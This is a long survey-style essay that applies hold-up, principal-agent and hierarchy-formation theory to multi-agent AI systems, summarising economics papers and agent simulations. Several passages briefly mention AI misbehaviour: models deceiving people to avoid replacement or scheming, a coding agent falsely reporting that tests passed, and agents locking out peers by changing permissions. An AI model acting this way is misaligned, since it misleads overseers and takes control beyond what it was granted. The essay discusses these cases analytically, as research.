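The hold-up problem arises when one party must spend money on a joint project before the parties have agreed how to divide the gains. The others can then ignore that expense when they bargain. A party that expects this may not invest at all.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates the problem with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing elsewhere. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the tycoon's consent to use the new skill. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper's consent is unnecessary because the tycoon could easily hire another skipper. The chef then gets half of the 240, and the 120 more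 than covers the cost of learning.

The chef would also invest if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper too can spend 100 to add another 240, for example by studying the local islands. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would share that gain with the chef and the tycoon, and so would not invest. Only the tycoon's ownership gets both of them to invest, even though the tycoon invests nothing. Hart and Moore conclude that if an asset is useless to everyone else without a particular agent, that agent should own it.

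Hart and Moore's paper builds on a 1986 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. No contract can cover every situation, and in this theory the owner of an asset is whoever decides how to use it in the situations the contract leaves out. Economists call this a residual control right. Hart and Moore reduce this right to the power to exclude others from the asset, and explain how that power gives the owner control over people. Workers who need a machine act partly in its owner's interest, even without being ordered to, because they will later have to bargain with the owner for access.

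An agent's instructions are incomplete in the same way. A designer may tell A to merge every change that passes the tests, but forget to say what A should do when two changes pass separately but fail together. A then has to choose one. If B and C learn that A usually keeps the change closer to its own design, they have a reason to write changes that resemble that design.

### What counts as an asset for an AI agent

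Credentials, merge rights and accumulated context can each give one agent more control than the others. Credentials, such as a database password, let their holder use a system that other agents cannot enter. A merge right lets its holder keep other agents' work out of the finished product. Accumulated context, which includes an agent's notes, message history and record of past decisions, is more like a skill than a piece of property, because it makes the agent better at a task.

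The analogy partly fails because an operator can often copy an agent along with its notes and history, whereas a chef cannot transfer years of training overnight. This makes the hold-up problem less serious for knowledge, provided the operator can access the notes and another agent can use them.

Copying an agent does less to reduce the control that comes from an exclusive right. If the operator copies A but leaves the merge right with the original, the copy is another programmer, and A's Shapley value rises from 2/3 to 3/4. If the copy also receives the right, A and its copy get 1/3 each, but B and C still get 1/6 each. If A and its copy work for the same user and act together, their combined share would be 2/3, the same as A had alone. To improve B's position, the operator has to give B the merge right too.

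Agents also don't own their assets in the ordinary sense, because an operator usually issues their credentials and can withdraw them. Holmström's *The Firm as a Subeconomy* makes a related criticism of Hart and Moore. Their model explains why individuals own assets, but in real firms the firm, rather than its employees, owns nearly all of them. On this view, A resembles an employee with the only key to a storeroom. Its control over B and C can be real, but it lasts only until the operator withdraws its credentials. The exception is an agent with enough access to change permissions itself, like those that locked out their peers in Anthropic's rewriting experiment.

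Agents also have different incentives from the chef, who refuses to train because he expects to lose money. An agent instructed to study a codebase will probably do it. Hold-up is more plausible between agents that serve separate users, since a user who pays for the preparation may object if another user's agent controls access to the result.

### Division of labour and lasting inequality between groups

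Inequality between roles may persist even when agents copy successful behaviour and those in a worse role can see that another role gets more. *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification* (Henrich and Boyd, 2008) shows why, using a model of human societies. In the model, two groups trade with each other, and each person takes either a high role or a low one. Two people in different roles produce a surplus *G*, of which the high role gets a fraction *γ* and the low role gets the rest. Two people in the same role produce no surplus. People copy those who are more successful, but mostly within their own group.

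Suppose most members of one group have come to take the high role. A member of the other group who also takes the high role usually meets someone in the same role and produces nothing. Members of the second group therefore do better in the low role, so they copy those who take it, even though the first group earns more.

The groups become unequal, and stay so, if

*Gβγ*(1 − *γ*) > 2*m*

where *β* measures how strongly differences in payoff affect learning, and *m* measures how much the groups mix. If *G* = 50, *β* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.7, the left side is 0.105. One way to read 2*m* is as the probability of learning from the other group instead of one's own, so inequality persists as long as people learn from the other group less than 10.5% of the time. Above that level, only the equal outcome is stable. Below it, the equal outcome is unstable, so even groups that start out almost the same drift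 apart. Inequality is less durable here than in the bargaining simulations of Axtell and colleagues in one respect, because enough mixing reliably ends it.

A more unequal split between the roles makes the division between groups harder to sustain. If the high role gets 90% of the surplus, the threshold falls from 10.5% to 4.5%. A second person in the high role would get nothing, but a person in the low role now gets barely more than that, so the poorer group has little reason to stay in the low role.

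Specialisation also raises output, which makes the inequality harder to object to. With *G* = 50 and *γ* = 0.7, everyone gets only 10.5 from trade in the equal outcome, because many meetings pair people in the same role. With complete specialisation and no mixing, one group gets 35 and the other 15, so even the poorer group gains. Human societies fit this pattern to some extent. *The Origins and Long-Run Consequences of the Division of Labor* (Depetris-Chauvin and Özak, 2016) found that economic specialisation in pre-modern societies was conducive to statehood and social hierarchy.

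Henrich and Boyd's model concerns unequal payoffs, and nobody in it directs anyone else. It applies most clearly to AI agents' memory. If planning agents learn only from a file of past plans and coding agents only from a file of past code, each group will get better at its own role and have little reason to try the other. A memory that both groups learn from works like a high rate of mixing in the model.

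### When divided tasks should leave agents equal

A fixed division of tasks should produce little hierarchy if the agents can easily replace whoever does each task. For this to work in practice, a substitute needs the permissions, the notes and enough remaining budget to finish the job. The same holds in property-rights theory. According to a VoxEU article on Hart's work, control of an asset matters little when the parties gain nothing special from dealing with each other and their contract has no gaps. The ability to look for a better partner then matters more.

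Letting several agents do each task can equalize control, even if not every agent can do everything. In the merging example, suppose A and B both have permission to merge, but C does not. Any two of the three agents can now complete the job, because C can write a change for either of the others to merge. All three Shapley values become 1/3. But B must be available when needed. If B is always too busy to merge, the team depends on A as before.

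When agents cannot make roles equally attractive, they can reduce the inequality by taking turns. In the design-and-build game, agents that alternate roles each get an average payoff of 2. Fixed roles give the same average across the agents, but the same agent always gets less. *Evolution of Cooperation, Differentiation, Complexity, and Diversity in an Iterated Three-person Game* describes a simulation in which societies that rotated the losing role lasted for many generations, while societies in which the same players always bore the losses were typically unstable. The fixed arrangement collapsed because the exploited players died out, so there is little reason to expect the same collapse among software agents that keep running however low their payoffs.

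When agents rotate roles, they also have to hand over whatever made each role influential. If B takes over the database but A keeps the only useful notes, B will have to ask A before every major change, and A will still control much of the design.

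## Delegation between agents as a principal-agent problem

When one agent hands a task to another, it usually knows less about the work than the agent doing it. Economists study this situation as the principal-agent problem. The principal hands over the task. Economists call the party that carries it out the agent, but "delegate" is clearer when every party is an AI agent.

### Hidden information and hidden action

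Adverse selection is a problem of hidden information, in which the delegate knows something about itself before the handover that the principal cannot check. In the standard example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is defective, but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore refuse to pay full price for any used car, so owners of good ones stop selling. An AI agent creates the same problem when it bids for a database task it cannot do well.

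Moral hazard is the problem of hidden action after the handover. An employee may slack off if nobody measures effort, and a coding agent told to run every test may run only three and report success. Either problem can cause agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the delegate's work produces.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply these ideas to language-model agents. In their definition, a delegated multi-agent system has a principal agent and a set of sub-agents. The principal splits a job into subtasks, assigns them, and combines the outputs into a single result, for example by a vote. Each sub-agent works from its own context and whatever it finds out during the task. The principal knows less than its delegates for three reasons:

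- A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. Sub-agents read material that the principal never sees, and their combined material may not fit in the principal's own window.
- A model's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical parameters. Even a principal that could read them would struggle to work out what the delegate will do.
- A delegate's explanation of a decision is usually an account written afterwards. The principal rarely sees the reasoning that led to the decision.

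A principal could in theory read everything its delegates read and write, but then it would save little by delegating.

Rauba and colleagues accept that this ignorance is harmless when delegates report truthfully and share the principal's goals. In their account, agency loss appears when goals diverge, because a delegate can then gain by hiding or distorting what it knows. They include scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the principal does not share, as an example. They classify it as moral hazard when the delegate is already working against the principal in secret, and as adverse selection when the delegate behaves well until it has won the principal's trust. Their evidence that models can have conflicting goals comes largely from tests in which a model deceives people, often after learning that they plan to replace it. This is weaker evidence that a model would deceive another copy of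 itself over an ordinary subtask.

### A bonus for results

Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner sees what the miner finds but not how hard the miner works. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from 1/3 to 2/3 but costs the miner $10 in effort.

With a fixed wage, the miner gets the same pay either way and saves $10 by slacking. The owner expects this and, since the miner has no other job to go to, sets the wage at zero. The owner's expected profit is 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000.

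Now suppose she pays a bonus of *w* only after a large find. Hard work raises the miner's chance of getting the bonus by 1/3, so it is worth the $10 effort cost if *w*/3 is at least $10. Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at $100, but $30 is enough.

| Arrangement | Effort | Owner's expected profit | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of $0 | Low | $1,000 | $490 |
| Bonus of $100 | High | $1,433 | $57 |
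| Bonus of $30 | High | $1,480 | $10 |
| Owner can see effort and pays $10 for it | High | $1,490 | $0 |

The owner still loses $10 with the $30 bonus because the miner earns $20 on average for effort that costs $10. The owner could recover that $10 only by fining the miner after a small find, which isn't allowed in this example.

The bonus works because the owner can tell a large find from a small one. A principal that cannot judge the finished work, such as an agent that asks a specialist for a security review, cannot reliably reward good work.

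### How control moves to the informed party

The miner affects how much the owner earns but makes no decisions for her. Many delegates also recommend what to do next, and their recommendations can give them control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed subordinate has this kind of control over an uninformed boss. The full model also covers how hard the boss and the subordinate each try to become informed.

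Let *B* be the principal's gain from her favourite project and *αB* her expected gain from the delegate's favourite. The delegate gets *b* from its own favourite and expects *βb* from the principal's. The numbers *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two parties' interests agree. With *E* and *e* again standing for the chances that the principal and the delegate become informed, their expected payoffs are

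principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − cost of learning

delegate: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − cost of learning

In each line, the first term covers the cases where the principal is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers the cases where only the delegate is informed and its proposal goes through. If neither is informed, they take no action and both receive a payoff of zero.

The delegate investigates until the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal benefit, (1 − *E*)*b* per unit of *e*, so it tries less hard when the principal is more likely to overrule it. Suppose the delegate's costs imply *e* = 0.9 × (1 − *E*), and the principal gains 10 from her own preferred option and 8 from the delegate's. If she never investigates, the delegate succeeds 90% of the time and her expected gain is 7.2. If she informs herself 20% of the time (*E* = 0.2), *e* falls to 0.72 and her expected gain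 falls to 2 + 0.8 × 0.72 × 8 = 6.6, even before subtracting the cost of her own research. She has to be informed more than 61% of the time to do better than if she never investigated.

A principal can therefore benefit from being busy. It is hard for her to promise not to check, though, because she will still be tempted to once the delegate has done its research. Giving the delegate the formal right to decide solves this problem. In the model, the delegate then works harder to become informed, but the principal can no longer stop a choice she knows is bad for her.

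Formal authority also affects what a delegate is willing to tell the principal. A delegate without the right to decide gains from helping the principal learn only if *β*, the share of its maximum benefit it would get from the principal's preferred option, is greater than *e*, the probability that it will be informed itself. If *β* is 30% and *e* is 70%, it does better to keep quiet. A delegate with the right to decide always gains from a better-informed principal, because the principal can only advise it. When goals differ, equal agents with separate decision rights may therefore share information more freely than subordinates do.

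The results about effort and silence depend on the delegate caring whose project wins, and a language model may not care. But the transfer of control requires only that one agent knows more and the other has good reason to follow its advice.

### When principal and delegate are peers

An agent cannot impose a contract on a peer the way a mine owner can set the terms of a miner's pay. Peers can also switch roles. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish a coordinator's delegation to a sub-agent from delegation between agents of equal standing, and note that peers may delegate to each other. Agent A might ask B to change the database in the morning, and B might ask A to review some code in the afternoon.

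A peer can be the principal in a delegation without controlling the work. If agent A gives agent B a database task because only B understands the database, A is the principal but B makes most of the decisions.

Two peers may fail to help each other even when both would gain from it. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) trained two simple learning programs that took turns over 20 steps. On its turn, a program could give up 1 point to give the other 100. Each learned only from its own score, and after 5,000 rounds of training neither helped the other, so both earned nothing.

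The researchers then gave each program one unit of internal money, which was worth no points but which it could offer the other in exchange for help. With the money, both helped at every opportunity and each earned 990 points. But the rules forced any program that received a payment to help, so the experiment shows what peers can achieve when something outside them enforces their agreements.

Memory can partly replace enforcement. In another example by Lu and colleagues, A can give up 0.1 points to give B 1 point, and B can later give A 9 points without losing any. If B's choice can depend on what A did, there is an equilibrium in which A helps and B rewards it. B then expects 6 points, compared with at most 5 if its choice cannot depend on the past. The arrangement is fragile because B loses nothing by keeping A's help without rewarding it.

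### Stars, chains, trees and mutual delegation

With more than two agents, the pattern of delegation determines who can notice a problem and who can act on it. In a star, one coordinator delegates to every worker. In a chain, each agent delegates to the next. In a tree, the coordinator's workers delegate to workers of their own. In mutual delegation, any agent can give a task to any other. The table applies when agents see only the work they asked for.

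| Structure | Who observes the work | Who can correct it | Who can replace whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | The coordinator sees every worker's output | The coordinator can return work to any worker | The coordinator can replace any worker, but no worker can replace the coordinator |
| Chain | Each agent sees the next one's output | A correction from the top has to pass through every agent on the way | Each agent can replace the next, which may cut off everyone further down |
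| Tree | Managers see their own teams' output, and the top agent sees the managers' summaries | Managers correct their teams, but a clash between teams has to go to a shared superior | Managers can replace their workers, and the top agent can replace managers |
| Mutual | Each agent sees the work it requested | Each can ask for changes, but the other can refuse | Each can take its next task elsewhere, but none can remove another |

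A star network gives authority to a central coordinator, but control can shift to the workers as the network grows. A coordinator with time to check six outputs thoroughly can check all of them if it has six workers, but only a fifth if it has 30. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* has fallen to 0.2, and most of the workers' proposals go through. Dividing the workers among five managers, six to each, makes thorough checking possible again. But the coordinator then depends on the managers' reports, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that monitoring is itself a delegated task with its own overhead.

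*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates the immediate delegator, who assigns a subtask, from the ultimate principal, for whom the whole delegation chain works. In a long chain, if agent B misunderstands the user and passes a task on to agent C, C can do exactly what B asked and still fail the user.

Small misunderstandings also accumulate. If each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − *ε*, the share lost after *k* handovers is

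1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*

If each handover loses 3%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates a total loss of 14.1% after five handovers and 26.3% after ten. The formula assumes that no one later in the chain notices and repairs an error, so a chain whose last agent can ask the user questions should do better. However, agents might not ask. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Current models mostly comply unless a request triggers a safety rule, so a subtly wrong instruction can pass through several agents unchallenged.

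Permissions can also lose their connection to the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coordinator that summarises the user's request and passes part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the common authorisation standard OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover well, but existing protocols cannot prove which person authorised an action three or four handovers later.

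A widely proposed remedy is to give each delegate no more authority than its delegator had, and preferably less. For example, an agent whose task is to summarise documents should not inherit the right to change them. This limits the damage a mistaken delegate can do, but it does not prevent the request from changing as agents pass it on.

Lu and colleagues compared delegation along a chain with mutual delegation, using three language models of different strength and price to solve school mathematics problems. The chain answered 98.6% of problems correctly, compared with 96.1% for mutual delegation, and cost about half as much. This gave it a higher score on a measure that combined the two (28.70 against 25.20). But a single central program chose the route in both versions, so the peers did not decide for themselves in either. The program also had only three routes to learn in the chain, compared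 with 189 combinations of actions under mutual delegation, which may account for much of the difference.

### Agents that serve different users

Even agents that serve their principals perfectly can produce poor results if they have different principals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each user is the principal of one agent and only the agents act.

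In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 if both choose the motorway and by 2 if both choose the beach road. Suppose the passengers value the routes in the same way. The motorway is then better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beach road, the passengers would get 6 and 2, an average of 4.

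This is a failure of cooperation. A failure of control would occur if a car took the motorway when its own passenger preferred the beach. Either failure can come from the agents' goals (alignment) or their abilities (capability), which gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar are the car's preferences to its passenger's? | How much of what the car could achieve, given the other car's choice, does it achieve? |
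| **Cooperation** | How close are the cars' preferences to what is best for the group? | How much of the gap between the worst selfish outcome (3) and the best joint one (4) do the cars close? |

Users can get a bad result even when they control their agents perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every agent has exactly the same preferences as its user and never makes a mistake, yet the only equilibrium gives the users almost none of the benefit they could have had. In some of these games, the agents' preferences are also almost identical.

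Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the users' average loss. If the agents give the users' interests the right relative weights, the limit is

*M* + *r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *C*) × (*w*\* − *w*₀)]

*M* grows with the misalignment between agents and their users, and *r* converts agents' payoffs into users' payoffs. The difference *w*₀ − *w*ₑ is the harm from individual mistakes, *C* is the agents' collective capability, and *w*\* − *w*₀ is the gap between the best joint outcome and the worst selfish one. For the two cars, *M* and the harm from mistakes are zero and *r* is 1, so the limit is (1 − *C*) × (4 − 3). If the cars do not cooperate at all, *C* is 0 and the limit is 1, which equals the passengers' loss.

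The condition about weights matters for equality because fully aligned and capable agents maximise the total of their own payoffs. If one agent's payoffs are on a larger scale than the others', the group will favour that agent's user, even though no agent has authority over another.

In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes each, users did better as any of the four measures rose, which supported the theory. Alignment had more effect than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The model leaves out agents that pass work on to other agents. Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending it to users who can also act themselves, and to cases where users and agents are not matched one to one.

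### When competition among delegates helps

A principal that cannot check one delegate's work may learn more by giving the same task to several. Suppose A has found two solutions. The first is worth 9 to the principal and 1 to A, and the second is worth 5 to the principal and 4 to A. If A is the only delegate, it submits the second and the principal gets 5. If A knows that B can offer the principal a solution worth 7, it submits the first, because the second would lose, and the principal gets 9.

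In *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) prove more generally that when delegates know one another's solutions, the principal can get a solution at least as good as the second-best delegate's best one. The principal doesn't need to pay the delegates or know beforehand how good their solutions are likely to be.

The guarantee is weak if one delegate is far better than the rest. If B's best solution were worth only 3, A could safely submit the one worth 5. Competition can also fail when delegates do not know what the others have found. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the delegates also differ in skill, or their interests are unfavourably tied to the principal's, there can be an equilibrium in which they all submit the solutions worst for the principal.

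Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, adapted this approach to language models. They compare one delegate that generates all the candidate answers with several that generate the same total between them. The principal does at least as well with several if three assumptions hold:

- The delegates are equally skilled and generate equally many candidates.
- Their preferences do not tend to run against the principal's.
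- No delegate submits an answer when it has another that is better for one side and no worse for the other.

In the main test, three small language models acted as delegates and submitted answers to mathematics problems over up to 20 rounds. Another model ranked the answers, and each delegate became more likely to submit answers that had ranked well. The method solved 34.8% of a set of competition problems, compared with 33.0% for the best alternative, and 64.3% of a set of school problems, compared with 62.8%. It also gained 1.4 percentage points on the competition problems when all three delegates were copies of one model. The improvements were modest, and the models were weak by current standards.

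Zhu and colleagues suggest that competition helps the strongest delegate most and may mislead weaker ones, but their results are mixed. The strongest model improved most on the competition problems but did slightly worse on the school problems, where the others improved. In another test with a different principal, the weakest delegate's accuracy fell from 18.7% to 16.1%.

Peers can use this kind of competition only if they accept somebody's choice of winner. If one of the peers chooses, it gains authority over the rest.

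### Delegates without wages or stable preferences

The miner dislikes effort and wants money, whereas a language model is paid nothing and may behave differently if someone rewords its prompt. Tomašev and colleagues grant that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although models have pursued one in controlled tests. Rauba and colleagues reply that the rational, self-interested actor is a simplification for people too, and may fit language models better because developers train them to optimise explicit objectives. But training a model on an objective does not show that it will pursue a stable goal when another agent gives it a subtask.

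Some delegates do have something like a wage, because a company sells their work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a delegate that chooses which model to use and how much computation to spend, while the customer sees only the output. Charging by computation gives the company poor incentives to choose what is best for the customer, even if the delegate has no motive of its own.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether models respond to private incentives stated in a prompt. An agent could take a reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger in its partner's task. Uncovering the danger produced a benefit of 1 for the pair, and the experiment varied how they split it. With a fee of 0.10, an agent gave up 0.45 in total by helping, so it gained only if its share was more than 45%.

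OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely, always helping when its share was just above the threshold and never when it was just below. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off, even though it correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. But in a version of the game where its partner also made real choices, Fable 5 helped in 56% of cases when helping was free and 6% when the fee was 0.15. Private incentives can therefore affect how language models behave, but knowing which model it is or how it behaved in one setting is not enough to predict how much.

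Hidden information can cause agency loss even without selfish motives. Economists had a theory of communication among team members with identical goals before Aghion and Tirole added conflicting ones. Suppose agent B reads 40 files and notices that one table stores dates in two formats, but leaves this out of its summary to agent A because the detail seems unimportant. A then asks agent C for a report sorted by date, and the report comes out wrong. B told the truth, worked hard and wanted the project to succeed. The condition set by Rauba and colleagues, truthful reports and shared goals, is therefore not enough to prevent loss, because the reports must also contain what the principal turns out to need.

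A bonus would not have helped, because B did not know that the detail mattered. Giving C access to B's notes, or letting C question B directly, might have helped. The right remedy depends on the cause of the error, but A sees only a faulty report. Tomašev and colleagues observe that it is hard to tell incompetence from malice when delegates work out of sight.

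## Simulations in which agents start equal

Theories of bargaining, task division and delegation predict which agent will gain control under given assumptions. Simulations can show whether learning agents behave as predicted. A researcher can give the agents the same rank and abilities, let them interact thousands of times, and record who gives way to whom.

### How agents learn who gives way

Agents can form a lasting ranking by playing a game with only two moves. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a pecking order, from research on animals, to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Their agents play Chicken, where each of two players chooses "hawk" (fight) or "dove" (yield). The table lists the first agent's score first.

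| | Other agent plays dove | Other agent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Agent plays hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

In each episode, the software divides six agents into random pairs, and each pair plays once. An agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent. Each agent has its own neural network, and the rules give none of them an advantage.

Small differences in aggression can grow in this game. If an opponent plays hawk with probability *q*, an agent averages 5 − 15*q* by playing hawk and −2*q* by playing dove. Hawk is the better choice only while *q* is below 5/13, or about 38%. An agent whose opponent plays hawk slightly more often than that learns to play dove, which rewards the opponent for playing hawk even more.

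Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominating another if its rate of playing hawk against the other was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's rate against it. They trained 300 separate populations, and the agents in each one settled into a stable set of dominance relationships, producing 248 different hierarchies in all. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. The rest ranked the agents in a single order from top to bottom, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each pair settled its relationship independently at random. A likely reason is that an agent uses the same network against every opponent, so winning against one may make it more likely to play hawk against the others. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the winner effect.

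Chance appears to have decided which agent ranked highest. Six agents can be ranked in 720 different orders. If every order were equally likely, 300 populations would produce about 245 different ones on average, which is close to the number of hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues found.

In a fully settled linear hierarchy of six agents, the top agent scores 5 in every game and the bottom agent scores −2. The second-lowest agent dominates only one of its five opponents and averages −0.6. The two lowest agents would therefore do better if everyone always yielded, because every agent would then score 0.

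But neither can escape by fighting. An agent that plays hawk against a superior usually meets another hawk and scores −10 instead of −2. The superior also loses 10, but it has learned to play hawk against that opponent every time. So every agent except the lowest enforces the hierarchy, although none has any authority to do so.

Enforcement depends on agents recognising one another. To test this, Rachum and colleagues replaced the number identifying the opponent with a random one in a fixed share of games, and trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy. The less reliably agents could identify their opponents, the weaker their dominance relationships were.

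Another experiment tested whether a hierarchy could outlast most of its members. The researchers replaced some agents in a trained population with untrained ones, which took over the old agents' numbers. Two experienced agents were enough to pass much of the old ranking on to four newcomers. In the median case, 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the agents they had replaced, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment resembles the recovery test for a stable hierarchy, and its result suggests that rank depended more on an agent's number than on the agent itself. The numbers work like the "dark" and "light" tags in the bargaining model by Axtell and colleagues, except that each number belongs to a single agent.

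In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for some time and then moved to another. Ranks may be even less stable among language-model agents, because a single message can change what an agent does next.

The game also makes equal outcomes hard to reach. Two agents that took turns playing hawk would average 1.5 each, which is better than always yielding, but these agents can't take turns because they see neither the round number nor the results of earlier games. With the scores in the table, the only stable outcomes for a pair are therefore unequal. This explains why one agent in each pair dominates, but the payoffs by themselves don't explain why the pairs form a ranking or why newcomers inherit it.

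Rachum and colleagues suggested several extensions, including a penalty for being dominant, goals that the agents share, and agents built on language models. Later simulations have used shared goals and language models, but their tasks and measures differ from the original's, so the results are hard to compare.

### A ranking among agents with a common goal

Agents in Chicken compete for every point, so their hierarchy might come entirely from conflict. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a hierarchy would also appear among agents trained to do one job together. Three simulated agents have 50 time steps to push a box around obstacles to a target. They receive rewards for pushing the box, bringing it closer and reaching the target, and penalties for collisions and leaving the area. They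 cannot send messages, but each can see the positions and speeds of the other two.

After 20,000 practice attempts, Chen and colleagues measured how much each agent's choice of action depended on the others. The gradient ∇*ᵢⱼ* describes how much agent *i*'s action would change if agent *j*'s position or speed changed slightly. Agent *i*'s net dependency is

*Dᵢ* = Σ_{*j*≠*i*} (|∇*ⱼᵢ*| − |∇*ᵢⱼ*|)

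The first term measures how strongly another agent responds to agent *i*, and the second measures how strongly agent *i* responds to that agent. The formula adds up the differences over all the other agents, so a high value means that the others depend on agent *i* more than it depends on them. Chen and colleagues call the agent with the highest value the leader.

Suppose Agents 2 and 3 respond to Agent 1 with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and Agent 1 responds to them with strengths of 0.2 and 0.3. Agent 1's net dependency is (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6. The three agents' net dependencies always add up to zero, because each response strength is added for one agent and subtracted for another.

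Leadership changed according to what the task required. In the first layout, with two obstacles and the target at the top left, Agent 1 led for steps 0 to 11, while the group pushed the box straight up. Agent 2 led for steps 12 to 37, while the group steered the box through the gap between the obstacles, and Agent 1 led again at the end. When Chen and colleagues moved the target to the top right, Agent 3 replaced Agent 2 as leader in the middle phase.

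The result also depended on the networks' random starting values. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with six sets of starting values in each of three layouts. In the first layout, Agent 1 led throughout in three runs, and leadership changed hands in the other three. Both patterns, which they call persistent and alternating dominance, also appeared in the other layouts.

However, Chen and colleagues' test for a hierarchy is almost impossible to fail. Under the published procedure, any difference in net dependency between agents counts as a hierarchy, however small. Values of 0.001, 0 and −0.001 would qualify. Exact ties are very unlikely among numbers calculated this way, so the procedure would probably yield a leader even among untrained agents. The long periods in which one agent stayed ahead are better evidence, but the researchers set no threshold for how large or how long a lead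 must be.

The agents also start in different places. Agent 1 begins 0.25 units directly below the box, while the other two begin 0.56 units away on either side. Chen and colleagues report one persistent leader, Agent 1. If the random starting values alone decided who led, Agents 2 and 3 should be persistent leaders just as often. The starting values may determine whether leadership alternates, but the layout seems to give Agent 1 an advantage. Retraining the agents with their places swapped would show how much of Agent 1's lead comes from its position.

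Net dependency also doesn't distinguish following an agent from merely responding to it. A collision deducts 50 points, so agents have good reason to watch a teammate that is in their way. An agent that blocked everybody else could therefore have the highest net dependency without directing the work.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rankings to both "talent", such as a good starting position, and "effort", by which they mean learning. They cite Agent 2's rise in the middle of the task as an example of effort. But they measured this rise while running networks that had already finished training, so Agent 2 was not learning as it took the lead. A simpler explanation is that training had already prepared its network for that part of the route.

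### Proposals and authority among language-model agents

Language-model agents can tell one another what to do, which makes a different kind of hierarchy possible. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated rural society called CAREB-MAS to test a theory by the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong. Fei described rural life as circles of relationships around each person, in which obligation and cooperation weaken with social distance.

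The main experiment uses 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, and lasts 30 rounds. Each round has four steps:

- The software groups the agents into communities, based largely on how closely they identify with one another on a scale from 1 to 5.
- Agents make speeches to their community and propose how its members should divide their working time among three goods.
- Each agent decides how to divide its own time.
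- The community pools what its members produce and shares it out according to their preferences.

No agent has to accept a proposal, so each community is a flat team. In the symmetric version, every agent starts equally skilled at producing all three goods. In the complementary version, each of three groups is better at producing a different good.

Ji and colleagues report that a stable division of labour emerged in both versions. Their measure of this, a lock-in score with a maximum of 1, reached 0.972 with symmetric skills and 0.985 with complementary skills.

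These scores are weak evidence that agents specialised. Ji and colleagues define lock-in in two ways, as the similarity between an agent's skills and its preferences, and as the similarity between its skills and how it divides its production. Both definitions compare only proportions, so by the second, an agent that is equally skilled at making all three goods and always spends a third of its time on each scores a perfect 1 without specialising.

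The score also tends to rise even when an agent's behaviour stays the same, because working on a good increases the agent's skill at producing it. Suppose an agent starts with a skill of 2 in each good and always divides its time 60/30/10. Its similarity score is 0.85 in the first round. After 30 rounds, its skills are 20, 11 and 5, and the score is 0.997. High lock-in therefore shows that agents formed steady habits, but not that they divided the tasks among themselves. When Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the program that simulate emotion, ethical judgment and social identity, the symmetric score was just as high, at 0.979.

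Ji and colleagues gave each agent an authority score in every round, which was higher the more closely other agents' final decisions matched what it had proposed to them. Their finding most relevant to control is that the number of proposals an agent made to others was by far the best predictor of this score. When skills were symmetric, an agent whose number of proposals was one standard deviation higher had an authority score 0.820 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. When skills were complementary, the difference was 0.780 standard deviations. The complexity of an agent's speeches, its accumulated wealth and its sense of identity with the group had no reliable effect of their own.

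Ji and colleagues conclude that authority comes from agenda control, meaning influence over what the group considers. But part of this link follows from how they define authority. An agent that proposes nothing to others automatically gets an authority score of 0, so agents that make proposals must score higher on average.

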